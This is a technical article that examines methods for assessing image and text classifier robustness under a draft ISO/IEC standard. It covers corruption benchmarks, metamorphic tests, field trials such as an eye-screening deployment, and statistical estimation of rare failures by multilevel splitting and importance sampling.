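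Severity can also be based on human perception. Image-quality researchers choose levels so that equal steps look like equal changes to people. ISO/IEC 29170-3, an image-evaluation standard from ISO (2026), has an annex on reconstructing a scale of just noticeable differences, the smallest changes people can detect, and another on having observers compare images in groups of three. Such a scale would make fog and noise easier to compare. But it would not show how often a car encounters either, and networks can fail on changes people barely notice. For road signs, it seems more useful to measure severity in physical units and check that people can still read the sign.

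Becker and colleagues also built COCO-Degradation, a benchmark for object detectors. It applies 59 kinds of degradation to 5,000 images: 19 in the style of ImageNet-C, 24 from image-quality research and 16 based on real camera or system failures. At the same nominal level, the ImageNet-C corruptions generally harmed the detector more than those from image-quality research. The camera failures often caused abrupt breakdowns that the standard corruptions do not represent well, which supports bottom-up work.

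The benchmark also shows why assessors must check the labels. Elastic distortion moves objects within the picture, but their recorded positions don't change, so part of the measured loss comes from wrong labels.

### Averages and familiar corruptions

An average over many families can hide a serious weakness in one of them. If a network fails on 2% of images in 14 families and on 60% in the fifteenth, its average failure rate is 5.9%, almost the same as that of a network that fails on 6% in every family. Hendrycks and Dietterich publish the results for each corruption beside the mean. The draft's rule on testing each part of the domain against its threshold is also a reason to report each family's results separately.

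Fixing a model's weakness to one family of perturbations can also make it worse on others. Hendrycks and Dietterich cleaned images with a noise-removal filter before classifying them, and ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) rose from 76.7% to 82.1%. They think the filter removed fine detail from images that had no noise. After such a fix, an assessor should repeat the tests for every family.

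Developers often improve robustness by data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training images. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the benchmark's own corruptions, but *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) showed that leaving them out is not enough, because training on similar alterations can also improve results. In one experiment, networks trained on images made by overlaying shifted copies, which look like motion blur, did much better on motion blur although they had never been trained on it. Training on images with altered colours gave no such benefit.

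Mintun and colleagues then generated 30 new corruptions and selected the 10 least like those in ImageNet-C. They adjusted the severity so that a network with ordinary training performed about equally well on both sets.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new corruptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
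| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, improved the result on ImageNet-C by 8.8 points but on the new set by only 1.1. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix kept more than half of its gain on the new set, but the gain varied widely between corruptions. The error fell from 79.0% to 48.0% on one kind of noise, but only from 76.7% to 74.3% on a corruption called inverse sparkles. Five other networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation did not perform consistently worse on the new set, so the new corruptions were probably not harder in general.

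The result is less damaging for a standards assessment than for a research benchmark. If motion blur belongs to the intended domain, training the classifier on it is good engineering, and a test with new photographs will show how well the training worked. But that test is not evidence about perturbations the developers did not foresee. Mintun and colleagues recommend getting that evidence by keeping some dissimilar corruptions out of development entirely. The advice still applies, since *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes data augmentation as a dominant way to improve corruption robustness.

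Published scores also depend on small technical choices. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C, and reports the plain average error as well as the mCE. The images in the official download have light JPEG compression. Mintun and colleagues instead applied the corruptions in memory, and they say this difference can affect results for fine-grained noise. An assessor who compares two networks should test both with the same software.

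Formal standards now also include test specifications for corruptions. IEEE's *Standard for Robustness Testing and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based Image Recognition* (2023) sets out indicators for common corruptions and adversarial attacks.

### Text and tests without labels

For text, the draft points to CheckList, a 2020 method by Ribeiro and three co-authors. It includes two kinds of test that compare outputs before and after a change. An invariance test checks whether the output stays stable, for instance when the tester adds a random web address to the end of a social media post, one of the draft's examples. A directional test checks whether the output moves in an expected direction, as in the draft's sensitivity example with the added positive phrase. Ribeiro and colleagues found many failures in commercial language systems and in research models that did well on ordinary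 test sets.

Tests of this kind are called metamorphic tests. If T is the change, F the network's label and s its score for some property, they check that

F(T(x)) = F(x) for invariance, or s(T(x)) ≥ s(x) − ε for a directional test,

where ε is the largest fall the tester will accept. The same idea works for images. If software shrinks a sign to half its width, a network that estimates distances should place the sign about twice as far away.

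ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C, tests whether a model's prediction stays the same across a short sequence of slightly changing images. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that when an image was gradually rescaled, ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed its prediction between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

An invariance test doesn't check whether labels are correct, so its failure count can be higher or lower than the number of wrong answers. Among the 2,000 darkened photographs discussed earlier, it would count the five where darkening corrected an error as failures, but would miss any photograph that received the same wrong label before and after darkening.

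Text perturbations also need severity levels and a check that the correct answer hasn't changed. A guide to the EU's AI Act from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) describes a test for a system that detects false reports. The tester selects equal numbers of true and false reports and randomly replaces 5% of the words, using a general Spanish vocabulary. Most changes will be harmless, but replacing "not" or the name of a stolen object could make a consistent account contradictory, and the system might then be right to change its answer. Someone has to read the altered report before counting such a case as a failure. Testing at 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% would show whether failures increase gradually or begin when only a few words are changed.

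## What do field trials and benchmarks add?

Simulated perturbations test a network only on changes that somebody thought of. Empirical methods can uncover other problems, because they involve real use, human judgement or data collected elsewhere. The "Empirical methods" clause of ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 covers three such methods.

| Method | What the assessor observes | Who judges | Why a repeat may differ |
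| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Field trial | The system at work among its users | Engineers, users and outside experts | Weather, users and equipment change, and observers notice different things |
| A posteriori testing | Outputs with no single correct answer | People who rate each output after seeing it | Raters disagree |
| Benchmarking | Scores of several networks on the same data | The people who labelled the data and chose the metric | Other labels, metrics or training runs can change the ranking |

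### Field trials

ISO/IEC define a field trial as a "trial of a new system in actual situations for which it is intended", possibly with a restricted group of users. According to a note, "situation" includes how the system is used as well as the environment. A field trial of the road-sign classifier would therefore cover the driver, the dashboard display and the dirty windscreen as well as the network.

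The field trials listed in the references of GOST R 70462.1 (2022), the Russian edition of TR 24029-1, vary widely. They cover automated border control at Stansted Airport, a telephone service for rail travellers, and six systems that advised Irish wheat growers when to spray against a fungus. Weather differs between growing seasons, so a second trial of the spraying advice could give a different result even if the observers agreed on everything they saw.

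*A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the empirical methods in TR 24029-1 as covering both actual and simulated situations. A simulator can repeat the same conditions exactly. In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) value simulators for producing dangerous situations safely, but warn that differences between simulation and reality can undermine the results. They recommend moving back to real roads gradually and using what happens there to improve both the simulator and the system.

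### Google's eye-screening system in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina, caused by diabetes, that can lead to blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, a process that could take up to ten weeks. Google had developed a neural network that could assess an image in under ten minutes with over 90% accuracy.

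The network had already done well on Thai data. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) describes a test on 25,326 images from the national screening programme. All were gradable, meaning clear enough to assess.

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) then studied the system in eleven clinics, where they watched nurses at work and interviewed them. According to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, the fieldwork took place in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces, in partnership with the health ministry.

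In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%, because their quality was too low. Many clinics had no room they could darken for the photographs, and nurses had to work through long queues. Slow internet connections also caused delays, because the clinics had to upload each image for processing. Patients whose images the system rejected had to see a specialist, often at another clinic on another day.

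Rejecting a poor image is safer than guessing, and the draft Part 3 lets developers specify this kind of behaviour. But a test that uses only gradable images cannot measure how often the network rejects images. With 21% of images rejected, a network that was right on 95% of the images it accepted would give a correct result for only 75% of all images. If each patient had one photograph taken of each eye, between 21% and 42% of patients would have at least one rejected image, depending on how often both were rejected.

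Anyone with access to the records could check the count of rejected images, but the explanation for it depends on what the researchers saw and what the nurses told them, so another team might have stressed different causes. Beede and colleagues also found that the nurses differed in how well they could assess images themselves, so the system may have been more useful in some clinics than in others.

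A letter about the study, *From Proof of Concept to Production*, concluded that the technology was not yet working well in practice. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported more favourable results from a larger trial. Between December 2018 and March 2020, they screened 7,651 eligible patients with the system, and regional specialists checked every image as a precaution. The system detected vision-threatening retinopathy with an accuracy of 94.7%.

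The two results are compatible, because a network can diagnose accurately even when a clinic struggles to supply usable images. In the larger trial, 2,412 patients (31.5%) received a referral, but this total combines eye disease, poor vision and ungradable images. An assessor of robustness would need a separate count of referrals for ungradable images, which may result from the lighting in the clinic rather than the patient's health.

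### Judging outputs afterwards

Some tasks have too many acceptable outputs to list in advance. For example, "Keep site exit clear" and "Do not block the construction exit" could both be good translations of the same German road sign. For these tasks, people can use a posteriori testing, judging the outputs after the system has produced them.

To assess robustness this way, the developers could give raters translations of sharp and blurred photographs in random order, without saying which are which. The developers would then compare the share of misleading translations in the two groups. Hiding which photographs were blurred matters because a rater who expects blur to cause mistakes may judge those translations more harshly.

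The assessor also needs to know how far the raters agree. For this, ISO/IEC describe Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of cases on which two raters agree and pₑ is the share expected if they judged independently. Suppose two raters each judge the same 200 translations.

| | Rater B: usable | Rater B: misleading |
| --- | --- | --- |
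| Rater A: usable | 170 | 10 |
| Rater A: misleading | 6 | 14 |

The two raters agree on 92% of the translations, but most of that agreement is on good translations that are easy to judge. Chance alone would give 80.4%, so kappa is only 0.59. Rater A finds 10% of the translations misleading and rater B finds 12%, so with a limit of 11%, the app would pass with rater A and fail with rater B. More raters and written instructions would help, but a confidence bound calculated from one person's ratings would not include the error from differences between raters.

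Software can replace some of the human work. BLEU, a metric that ISO/IEC mention for machine translation, measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with reference translations. Two laboratories scoring the same translation with the same references and settings will get the same result. But a correct translation can score low if it uses different words from the references, so developers still have to check that BLEU scores match human judgement.

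*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger example of a posteriori testing, in live medical care. The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where a language model warned some clinicians of possible mistakes. Independent physicians rated visits to identify errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. These averages show that the tool helped in normal use. Assessing its robustness would also require comparing the benefit between clinics, or between ordinary and unusual cases.

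### Finding a condition is easier than measuring its failure rate

A field trial can reveal unforeseen conditions because it exposes the system to many of them at once. Suppose there are 50 conditions that the developers of the road-sign classifier never considered, such as a sticker on a sign or a reflection from a shop window, and each affects one sign in 10,000. In a trial with 2,000 signs, the car has only an 18% chance of encountering any particular one. But it will encounter about nine of the 50 on average, and is almost certain to encounter at least one.

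Most of those nine will appear only once. The developers can add them to their list of perturbations, but they cannot estimate a failure rate from a single case. They also have to notice the failure, and if the classifier misreads a sign on an empty road and nothing happens, the error may go unrecorded unless someone later reviews the images.

Rare and serious failures require far more exposure. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. They used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the test cars cause no deaths, the zero-failure bound gives a distance of

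2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour covers 21.9 million miles a year. At that rate, this would take 12.5 years, and demonstrating more ambitious claims would take much longer.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Miles | Years for 100 cars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no deaths occur | 275 million | 12.5 |
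| Death rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 |
| Death rate lower than that of human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 500 |

The second distance is so long because an estimate that precise requires observing about 96 deaths. The third gives the developers an 80% chance of success. Less serious outcomes are easier to measure. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough for the first kind of claim.

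Robotaxis have since provided this kind of evidence. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo, compared its crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. They found 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death. Comparing only deaths would have revealed little, because at the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause an average of 0.6 deaths over that distance, and none 54% of the time.

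The mileage count starts again from zero when a network is retrained because, as Ullrich and colleagues point out, fine-tuning changes its weights and makes earlier validation obsolete. Developers can argue that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, but they need separate tests to support that claim.

### What a shared benchmark can compare

A field trial usually tests one system in one set of places, so networks from different developers are hard to compare. A benchmark gives everyone the same data, metric and rules. Corruption benchmarks such as ImageNet-C cover artificial changes, and others cover attacks. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) covers natural distribution shift, where the data come from a new hospital, camera, region or period.

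One of the ten datasets in the WILDS benchmark, Camelyon17-WILDS, contains small patches of tissue images, and the network must decide whether each shows a tumour. A standard network trained on images from three hospitals was right on 93.2% of new images from those hospitals but only 70.3% of images from another hospital. Across the benchmark, methods designed to cope with distribution shift did not close the gaps between familiar and new conditions.

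ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 calls this kind of comparison a contrastive measure. The hospital data have an advantage over artificial perturbations because differences in staining, scanners and patients occur together, as they would in use. For the same reason, the result does not show which difference caused the errors.

The test set has 85,054 patches, but they all come from ten slides at a single hospital, so they give the assessor only one independent observation of how the network will do at new hospitals. Koh and colleagues chose this hospital because its images looked the most distinctive, so the drop may be larger than at a typical hospital.

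A network's accuracy also depends on the random weights it starts training with. Koh and colleagues trained the tumour network several times with different starting weights, and its accuracy at the new hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. One network could therefore beat another by five points just because of its starting weights. A benchmark should either score one fixed network, as an assessor would, or compare training methods over many runs.

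Competition rankings can be just as fragile. In a paper that TR 24029-1 cites, Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018) found that an algorithm's rank in biomedical image analysis competitions often depended on the test data, the ranking scheme and the people who had labelled the images. Many organisers had also published too little information for others to reproduce or interpret the results.

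### Reused tests and familiar images

A benchmark becomes less reliable when developers use it repeatedly to choose between networks. Suppose 100 networks all have a true accuracy of 90%, and their developers test each on the same 2,000 photographs. If the networks' errors were independent, the highest score would average about 91.7%. In practice, networks tend to fail on the same difficult photographs, which makes this overestimate smaller.

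Evidence from ImageNet suggests that reusing a test set sometimes does less harm than expected. Recht and colleagues (2019) found that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNetV2, the rebuilt test set mentioned earlier, but the ranking of the classifiers changed little. Gains on the old test set corresponded to even larger gains on the new one. If developers had mainly been fitting their networks to the old test images, those gains should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy to slightly harder images in the new set. A benchmark can therefore rank networks correctly but poorly estimate how often each will fail.

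Overlap between training and test data is a separate problem, because a network can score well by remembering images. In *Do We Train on Test Data?*, Barz and Denzler (2020) found that 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10, and 10% of those in CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 categories, had duplicates or near-duplicates in the corresponding training set. If a network gets every repeated image right and fails on 2.0% of the whole test set, its failure rate on the new images is 2.2% with a 10% overlap and 4.0% with a 50% overlap.

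Developers who train on images from the web may not know how much of a public benchmark their training data contain. Organisers can reduce both problems by keeping the test images secret and limiting the number of attempts. An assessor of a single product can instead collect new photographs after the developers have finished training, and can match them to the product's domain of use.

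## How can very rare failures be estimated?

A failure that random noise causes once in a billion images will almost never appear in a set of test photographs. To study such failures, an assessor can take a single photograph, describe the noise that might affect it as a probability distribution, and have a computer search for the rare noise patterns that change the network's label. The draft Part 3 from ISO and IEC covers this approach in its clause "Assessment through statistical reliability engineering". The clause also mentions entropy and dropout, which measure a network's uncertainty, not its failures.

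### The violation probability of one photograph

Let X be a noisy version of a photograph of a stop sign, drawn from a stated noise distribution. Before a classifier chooses a label, it gives every label y a number z_y(X), and the highest number wins. If c is the label of the original photograph, the score

s(X) = max over y ≠ c of [z_y(X) − z_c(X)]

is negative while the label stays the same and positive once another label has overtaken it. For example, if "stop" gets 9.0 and the runner-up, "give way", gets 2.0, the score is −7. In this notation, the violation probability is

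p = P(s(X) ≥ 0).

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) proposed this quantity as a measure of robustness. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the same definition to train networks that rarely fail under noise.

Plain sampling estimates the failure probability p by drawing n noisy versions of an input and calculating the fraction that fail. The relative error, which is the standard error divided by p, is about 1/√(np) for small p.

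| Violation probability | Draws for a relative error of 10% | Time at 10,000 images per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 1 second |
| 1 in a million | 100 million | 2.8 hours |
| 1 in a trillion | 100 trillion | 317 years |

### Multilevel splitting

Failures may be rare, but near-failures are less so. Multilevel splitting, which Kahn and Harris described in 1951 for particle physics, uses this to break one tiny probability into several larger ones. If L₁ < L₂ < … < 0 are rising score levels, then

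p = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ 0 given that s has reached the level before).

Webb and colleagues adapted a version that chooses the levels as it runs:

1. Draw N noisy versions of the photograph and calculate their scores.
2. Set the level so that the top 10% of the scores reach it. If that level would be above zero, use zero.
3. Multiply the running estimate by the share of versions that reached the level.
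4. Discard the other versions and replace them with copies of the survivors.
5. Change every version slightly at random, many times over. Undo any change that takes the score below the level. If some noise patterns are more likely than others, also undo some changes towards unlikely ones. These moves form a Markov chain, and after enough of them the copies behave almost like fresh draws from above the level.
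6. Return to step 2 until the level reaches zero. Stop early if the estimate falls below a chosen minimum, because the network may have no failures to find.

Here is an invented run with 1,000 versions of the stop sign.

| Round | Level | Share reaching it | Running estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −5.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −3.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | −2.7 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 4 | −1.7 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
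| 5 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.000001 |

The estimate is one in a million, although no step required measuring a probability below 10%. If the draws at each level were independent, the relative error would be about √(6 × 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000)), or 23%. With 100 moves per version between rounds, the run takes 501,000 calls to the network, each classifying one image. Plain sampling takes about 18.5 million calls for the same precision. For a probability of one in a trillion, splitting takes twelve rounds and 1.1 million calls, while plain sampling takes about 9 trillion.

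### Checks against plain sampling

Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a small network that predicts from six numbers whether two cars will collide. The network came with 500 properties, and formal methods had already shown that 172 of them could be violated. Splitting found violations of exactly those 172. Plain sampling missed eight of them, even with 10 billion draws.

| Network | Plain sampling | Splitting |
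| --- | --- | --- |
| Car collisions | 10 billion draws, about 3 minutes | About 3 seconds |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, small networks | 5 billion draws, about 20 minutes | A few minutes |
| CIFAR-100 images, about 2 million weights | 5 million draws, about 1 hour | 5 to 15 minutes |

The two methods agreed closely where both were practical, which for the collision network meant violation probabilities above about 3 in 10 million. Below that, the main evidence for the estimates is that 30 repeated runs gave nearly identical results. This shows that chance error is small, but it does not rule out that the method misses the same failures every time.

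Keeping half the versions at each level instead of a tenth reduces chance error in theory, but Webb and colleagues found that it biased the estimates unless they used many more moves. They also needed more moves for CIFAR-10 images, which have about four times as many values as MNIST digits.

Splitting can reveal changes in robustness that a pass-or-fail check would miss. Webb and colleagues used it to track a digit classifier during training meant to protect it against changes of up to 0.1 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The training also helped against changes of up to 0.2, but robustness to changes of up to 0.3 began to fall after about 20 rounds.

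### From an estimate to a decision

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, developed the hypothesis test that the draft cites for comparing the violation probability with a critical probability. The test is a variant of splitting.

The algorithm keeps only a few noisy versions of the input, often two. At each step, it replaces the lowest-scoring version with a copy of another, then moves the copy at random while keeping its score above that of the version it replaced. The network fails the test if every version becomes a failure within m steps, and passes otherwise.

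With perfect moves, the number of steps before the network fails follows a Poisson distribution with mean N · ln(1/p), which is 46 for two versions and a critical probability of 10⁻¹⁰. A network exactly at that probability has about a 1% chance of lasting 64 steps, so setting m = 64 limits the risk of wrongly passing it to about 1%. At 50 moves per step, 64 steps take 3,200 calls, while plain sampling would need 46 billion failure-free tests to support the same claim. For a critical probability of 10⁻³⁰, m rises only to 167.

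Tit and colleagues say their method needs four orders of magnitude fewer calls than Webb's, but that figure compares one step of each algorithm, and theirs takes more steps. With the settings they quote, Webb's method needs about 10 million calls to estimate a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, which is about 3,000 times as many as theirs.

Part of the saving comes from giving up precision. With two versions, each step halves the estimate, so when the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰, a typical run gives an estimate of 2⁻⁴⁶, or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. The average over many runs is still correct because a few runs end early and give much higher estimates. Two versions are enough to decide a pass or a fail, but an assessor should not report the estimate as a measurement.

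Tit and colleagues compared the test with DeepPoly on handwritten digits, setting the critical probability at 10⁻³⁵. DeepPoly is a sound method for proving robustness, but it cannot prove robustness in every case where it holds.

| Largest change per pixel | Images DeepPoly proved robust | Images that passed the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.015 | 82% | 99% |
| 0.03 | 62% | 97% |
| 0.06 | 28% | 93% |
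| 0.1 | 22% | 85% |

The true share of robust images lies between the two columns, so at the largest change the two methods leave the robustness of 63% of the images undetermined. The test also runs on networks too large for most formal methods. ResNet-50 passed on 81 of 100 ImageNet photographs with changes of up to 0.02 and a critical probability of 10⁻¹⁵. This took an average of 1,537 calls and 34 seconds per photograph.

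One comparison used 225 cases from a collision-avoidance system for drones. A formal verifier proved the required property in 107 cases, rejected it in 112 and reached no decision in six. With a critical probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, the statistical test passed all 107 proven cases, but it also passed nine that the verifier had rejected. Ten repeated runs gave the same decisions.

Tit and colleagues attribute the nine errors to a critical probability that was still not low enough. It seems at least as likely that the random moves never reached the failures. These networks have only five inputs, so a compact failure region with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ would span about one ten-billionth of the allowed range of each input, which is finer than single-precision numbers can represent. The 1% guarantee does not cover errors from failures the moves never reach, because it holds exactly only when the chains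 of moves are infinitely long.

### Importance sampling

Another approach is to draw from a different distribution, q, in which failures are common, and then correct for the change. If π is the original noise distribution, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ π(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where the sum runs over the draws that fail.

Suppose a change in brightness, B, follows a standard normal distribution, and the classifier fails when B exceeds 4.75. This happens about once in a million draws. If the assessor draws B from a normal distribution centred on 4.75 instead, half the draws fail. About 540 draws then give a relative error of 10%, compared with 100 million for plain sampling.

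Now suppose the classifier also fails when B is below −4.5, which is more than three times as likely as the first kind of failure. The shifted distribution almost never produces such values, so the assessor would still report about one failure in a million instead of the true 4.4, and nothing in the results would look wrong. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), which uses a neural network to design q for tests of automated vehicles, warns that this kind of underestimate is dangerous and extremely hard to detect. Its method needed 43 times fewer samples than plain sampling.

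A good q is harder to find for images, which have thousands of values, so Webb and colleagues chose splitting. *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) uses adversarial attacks to find failures and then samples around them. It reports accurate estimates on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the method depends on the attack succeeding and cannot handle inputs as large as ImageNet photographs.

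Two papers from autumn 2026 address separate failure regions. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) builds q from several distributions that repel one another, so they do not all settle on the same region. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) starts with broad coverage and then refines q. Both methods make an assessor less likely to overlook a region, but neither can rule it out for a network whose failures are unknown.

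### Behaviour that no test has shown

The draft's clause on targeted tests cites a method from ordinary software testing for estimating reachability. *Statistical Reachability Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2023) compares three estimators of how likely a program is to reach a state, such as a crash, that no test run has reached.

The Laplace estimator is (c + 2)/(n + 4), where n is the number of runs and c is the number that reached the state. If none of 10,000 runs reached it, the estimate is 0.02%.

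The Good–Turing estimator estimates the chance that the next run reaches an unseen state. It is the number of states that appeared exactly once, divided by the number of runs, n. If 12 states appeared once each in 10,000 simulated drives, the chance that the next drive reaches an unseen state is about 0.12%. This is also an upper limit on the chance of reaching any particular unseen state. If no state appeared exactly once, the estimator gives zero and is of no use.

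The third estimator uses the program's structure. Suppose all 1,000 runs reached state A but none went on to its successor, B. The estimated probability of B is 2/1,004, or 0.20%. If only three runs reached state C, the estimate for C's unseen successor is 0.003 × 2/7, or 0.09%. (Lee and Böhme print 0.06% because of a slip in the arithmetic.)

Tests on ten ordinary programs used a tenth of the runs expected to be needed to reach the target once. The structural estimate was off by a factor of about 8 on average, compared with 19 for Laplace and 257 for Good–Turing. The Laplace figure follows almost entirely from the formula. If p is the probability that a run reaches the target, and none of n = 0.1/p runs reaches it, the estimate is 2/n, or 20 times p.

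These methods do not transfer directly to a classifier. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) notes that the risk of finding a bug with the next test is no greater than the chance that it covers new code. But an ordinary image classifier runs much the same code on every photograph, so one photograph can cover nearly all of it. The structural estimator is more promising for the whole car, where one event leads to another. For example, the classifier misreads a sign, the car accelerates, and it enters a school zone at 80 km/h. The assessor could estimate the probability of the last step even if the simulations had reached only the second.

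### When the samples miss the failures

Multilevel splitting assumes that a higher score means a version is closer to failure. Suppose that grey noise steadily raises the stop sign's score to −1 but never changes its label, while one noise pattern in 10,000 leads to a failure. In about 90% of runs with 1,000 versions, no version starts with that pattern. The versions then move towards the highest scores that grey noise can produce, and small moves cannot take them to the rare pattern because the images in between score below the current level.

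Repeating the run may not help. With two versions per run, ten runs together have only a 0.2% chance of starting with the rare pattern, so they could easily all give the same wrong answer. A more useful check is to start some runs from known failures, such as those an attack has found, and see whether the ordinary runs ever reach the same regions.

Even with a good score, the copies stay too similar to one another if they are moved too few times. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026), which applies splitting to communication networks, notes that the estimate is unbiased only under ideal independent draws. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) improves the moves by using the network's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the score, but the assessor then needs access to the network's internals.

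If an assessor sees only the final label, there are no intermediate scores, and splitting becomes plain sampling. A similar problem arises when testing whether a prompt makes a language model break its safety rules, since the result may be only yes or no. *SCARCE* (2026) learns intermediate events from data to estimate how often models break these rules across many users.

### Dependence on the noise distribution

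As with an operational profile, a small error in the assumed noise distribution matters most when failures are rarest. In the brightness example, where failures occur only above 4.75, a 10% larger standard deviation raises the probability of failure from one in a million to about eight in a million. If the probability had been one in a trillion, the same change would multiply it by 80.

Nobody can check the distribution of real camera noise down to probabilities of 10⁻¹⁵. A loose cable that ruined one image in a billion would cause far more failures than the modelled noise. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimator for unknown noise distributions. For a road-sign camera, a simpler precaution is to repeat the estimate with several plausible distributions and report the highest failure probability.

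### Do these methods explore the entire input space?

According to the draft, such methods "are not sound but can explore the entire input space". The nine wrong passes in the drone test confirm that the methods are not sound.

The claim about the entire input space is much too strong. A search can reach only inputs that the noise distribution allows, which for images usually means small changes to one photograph. The draft introduces the clause as a way to evaluate local robustness. Webb's collision tests covered wider ranges of inputs, but random draws can still miss a small failure region that an attacker could exploit. ResNet-50 normally takes images with 150,528 values, and 1,537 calls can explore only a tiny part of that space.

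The draft also says that multilevel splitting divides the input space, but the method divides the range of scores. An assessor who took the draft literally might think the method had searched every part of the input space in turn.

Methods that do cover a whole region are more demanding. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses samples to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, then divides the space into pieces along it. From these pieces it calculates a range guaranteed to contain the probability of safe behaviour.

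Extending a result from one photograph to the whole domain is subject to the ordinary limits of sampling. Suppose the developers test 2,000 independent photographs, which would take about 19 hours at ResNet-50's speed, and all of them pass at 10⁻¹⁵. The 95% upper bound on the share of photographs that would fail the test is still 0.15%. Noise could often change the labels of the photographs that fail, so the results do not support a claim of 10⁻¹⁵ for road signs in general.

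## Can indirect scores replace counted failures?

Splitting and importance sampling search for rare failures, but the draft Part 3 also allows scores that can be calculated without observing any. These scores use the network's gradients, the shape of its outputs, its confidence, or the results of retraining it. Such a score can replace a count of failures only if it reliably tracks how easily the network fails.

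### CLEVER: an estimated safe distance

In the clause "Assessment through separability metrics", ISO and IEC describe a method that estimates the smallest input change that alters a network's label. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) derives this method, the CLEVER score, from a simple inequality.

Let g(x) be the lead of the current label over a rival, such as the 7 points by which "stop" led "give way" in the earlier example. Suppose g never changes by more than L per unit of distance near the photograph x₀. L is then the local Lipschitz constant, and

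g(x₀ + δ) ≥ g(x₀) − L · ‖δ‖,

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, here the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The rival cannot overtake while ‖δ‖ is below g(x₀)/L. With a lead of 7 and L = 3.5, every change smaller than 2.0 is safe.

L equals the length of the steepest gradient in the region, and nobody can check the gradient at every point. CLEVER estimates it from samples:

1. Draw 1,024 random points within a distance R of the photograph, calculate the gradient of g at each and keep the greatest length.
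2. Do this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. Extreme value theory allows only three families of distributions for the maxima of large samples, and this one has a finite upper limit.
4. Use the fitted upper limit as L. The score is g(x₀)/L, or R if that is smaller.
5. Repeat for every rival label and take the lowest score.

Weng and colleagues found that the reverse Weibull distribution fitted the maxima for nearly all their images. But the distribution can fit well even if every sample missed a steep spot. If the steep spot fills one ten-millionth of the region, all 512,000 draws will miss it 95% of the time.

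This problem is worse for images because almost all the volume of a ball in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image lies just under its surface. The experiments used R = 5, which gives a uniformly drawn point a chance of about 10⁻²⁷ of lying within 4.9 of the image. The attacks in the same experiments mostly needed changes smaller than 1. CLEVER therefore measures gradients far from the image and relies on the assumption that there are no steeper ones close to it.

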